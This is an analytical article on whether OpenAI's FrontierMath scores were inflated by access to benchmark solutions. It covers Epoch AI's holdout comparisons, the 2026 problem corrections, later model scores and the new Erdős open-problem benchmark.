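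Glazer commented on these gaps in March 2025, before Epoch had tested o3. He wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant, and guessed that they came from some combination of extreme computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting (taking the most common answer across attempts). He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get such performance from o3-mini, and certainly not performance strong enough to solve olympiad problems with ease. The previous December, he had expected o3 to win an olympiad gold medal easily.

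Glazer also had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and he found the model fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking until it reached an answer. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised an answer would have little need to search for it. But a model can also write plausible working for an answer it already has, and outsiders could not read the reasoning.

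The gap between 10% and 25% is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the test, because repeating a memorised answer takes little computing power, and an o3 trained on the answers should have done well in Epoch's test too. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems Epoch used, yet the released o3 failed about nine in ten of the 290. OpenAI could in theory have trained the December version on the answers and the released version without them, but nobody has produced any evidence of that.

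### The check that Glazer promised

Glazer had said that Epoch would use the holdout set to verify o3's score, but Epoch does not appear to have published a holdout result for any version of o3. Its April test used 290 problems that it called "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private". "Private" meant only that the problems were not public, though the name is easy to mistake for that of the holdout set.

There is no sign that Epoch ever tested the December version, on the holdout set or on anything else. The 25% score therefore still rests on OpenAI's own report and Glazer's opinion that it was accurate.

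Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. Epoch tested the model within three months and published a score less than half of OpenAI's. OpenAI later let Epoch test another model, GPT-5.4, before its release. Romer's prediction came true only in a narrower sense. Glazer had described a test of the announced model on problems new to OpenAI, and that test never appeared, though nothing suggests that OpenAI refused to allow it.

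Romer had also warned that OpenAI could obtain the held-out solutions and make sure its models did very well on those problems. OpenAI did not do so for the released o3. A model that knew all 53 held-out answers would have scored at least 18% on Epoch's 290 problems.

### Comparing shared and held-out problems

Epoch AI has published holdout comparisons for at least three later OpenAI models. The earliest, in October 2025, covered two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total, five of them held out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* followed in January 2026 with a comparison for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro came next and is the only one of the three with a published comparison for Tiers 1–3.

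| Model | Tier | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

Epoch AI gave only percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro, so the counts in the table are reconstructions. They add up to 18 of 48 problems in Tier 4 and 145 of 290 in Tiers 1–3, which fits the overall scores of 38% and 50%.

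The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally good at both groups of problems. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Epoch did not publish these p-values, but they can be calculated from the counts.

Only the result for Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that contamination would produce. With a success rate near 50% and groups of 237 and 53 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points. A 10-point gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.19). The gap would have needed to be roughly 15 points to be significant. Epoch also reported that the gap was not significant.

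There could still have been some contamination. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 42% of the problems in both groups without memorisation, and that it had also memorised about one in six of the shared answers. Its score on the shared problems would then be about 52%, which is what Epoch found. A holdout set of 53 problems is too small to distinguish this from luck. But the result rules out wholesale memorisation, because GPT-5.4 Pro failed about 114 problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

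In Tier 4 the gap was reversed each time. The groups are so small that the standard error is unreliable, so the p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts. The p-value is about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The GPT-5.2 Pro result is significant by the usual convention, but in the opposite direction from what contamination would produce. Epoch summed up that result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

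All three models faced the same 48 Tier 4 problems, so their results are not three separate pieces of evidence. If the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier, every model will do better on them, which could hide some contamination by offsetting the points a model gained on the shared problems.

The same uncertainty affects Tiers 1–3, where the 10-point gap could exist only because the held-out problems were harder. The holdout set was probably not a random selection, since Epoch was still finishing it when OpenAI already had most of the other problems.

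Epoch could largely settle this by splitting the results of an Anthropic or Google model in the same way, since neither company has any of the shared solutions. If that model also did 10 points better on the shared problems in Tiers 1–3, the likely explanation would be that those problems are easier. If it did equally well on both groups, the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro would look more suspicious. Epoch has tested both companies' models on these problems but does not appear to have published the split.

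Mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath have also tested OpenAI's models informally with new problems. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too. Dan Romik, another contributor, devised a problem that he thought needed creative leaps, and he was amazed when o3-mini solved it, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Because both problems were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. Two problems are a small sample, but they are evidence that OpenAI's models could do hard mathematics they had not seen.

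OpenAI itself ran its ChatGPT Agent 16 times and Epoch graded the answers, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In such a test, the developer chooses how to set up the model and how much computing power to use, but it cannot grade answers to problems whose solutions it lacks.

### The errors that Epoch found in 2026

All these holdout comparisons used the original version of FrontierMath, which turned out to have many mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, and the figures above include that correction.

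On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. By the time Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, the proportion had risen to 42%. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4.

Errors of this kind usually make a model look worse than it is, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit when the official answer is wrong. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original Tier 4 and 19.5% when Epoch ran it on the corrected version. Part of that rise may come from other changes, such as a tenfold increase in the amount of text Epoch let a model process per problem.

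The errors make the older holdout comparisons less reliable. If they were equally common in the shared and held-out problems, they would have lowered both scores and probably narrowed any gap between them. If they were more common in one group, they could have created or hidden a gap. Epoch did not give the breakdown between the two groups when it announced the corrected version, so nobody outside Epoch can adjust the old figures.

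A wrong official answer can help show whether a model trained on the solutions, because a model that did may repeat the mistake instead of working out the correct answer. Epoch could search its records for cases where an OpenAI model gave the old, wrong answer to a problem shared with OpenAI. A few matches might be coincidence, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author, but many would be hard to explain that way. Epoch does not appear to have published such a search.

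The change in scores is a weaker version of the same test. A model that relied heavily on memorised answers should have lost points where Epoch AI changed those answers, and dropped in the ranking. Epoch found that scores rose for all the models and that their ranking stayed much the same. This is evidence against heavy memorisation by OpenAI's models, but not against their having memorised a few answers.

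### Scores of companies without access

Companies that had none of the shared solutions have also done well, and have sometimes led. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set records of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4. Google commissioned that test, though Epoch kept editorial control over the report. GPT-5 Pro then beat Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem.

By April 2026 OpenAI was ahead on the original Tiers 1–3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 52.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.9%. When the corrected version of FrontierMath came out in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

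Scores have since approached the maximum. Epoch AI obtained these results on the corrected Tier 4 between August and October 2026:

| Model | Developer | Had shared solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 95.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | No | 46.3% |

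Anthropic's results show that a company could get nearly every problem right without having the solutions. They do not prove that OpenAI's models earned their scores honestly, but they make cheating less necessary to explain those scores. The 98% that OpenAI advertised in *GPT-6 Astra* also agrees with Epoch's measurement, so the dispute over o3's two scores did not recur.

To score 100%, GPT-6.1 Sol had to solve the held-out problems in Tier 4. Those problems, including their statements, were the best-protected part of the benchmark. OpenAI would have gained little by recovering the statements from its records of earlier tests, since the best models could by then solve almost all of these problems.

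With scores this high, the holdout set is of little use for detecting memorisation. A model that gets everything right will score the same on the holdout and shared problems, even if it has memorised some of the shared answers.

### Testing without secret answers

In the March 2025 comment questioning FrontierMath's secrecy, Glazer suggested olympiad-style releases for future projects. Epoch might collect 30 new problems in a month, test all the models on them immediately, and then publish them, so developers would have no time to train on the problems.

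Thirty new problems a month would cost about $9,000 to $30,000 at the rates Epoch paid for the original problems. Each monthly score would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a model that solves a quarter of the problems, so it would take several months of results to separate two similar models.

Epoch AI has instead turned to unsolved problems, launching FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026. It charges a fee for the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch promises to offer these programs to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive access, which is the opposite of its arrangement with OpenAI for the original benchmark.

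In September it added a public benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

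This removes the need for a holdout set, at least at first. All 68 problems were still unsolved in August 2026, so models trained only on earlier material cannot have memorised a solution, and there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. Any company can practise on the problems during development, but none has a head start.

The protection will weaken as published solutions enter training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all the models on the rest.

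The benchmark is also far harder than FrontierMath, partly because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job in itself. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. In the first round of tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra reached five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000.
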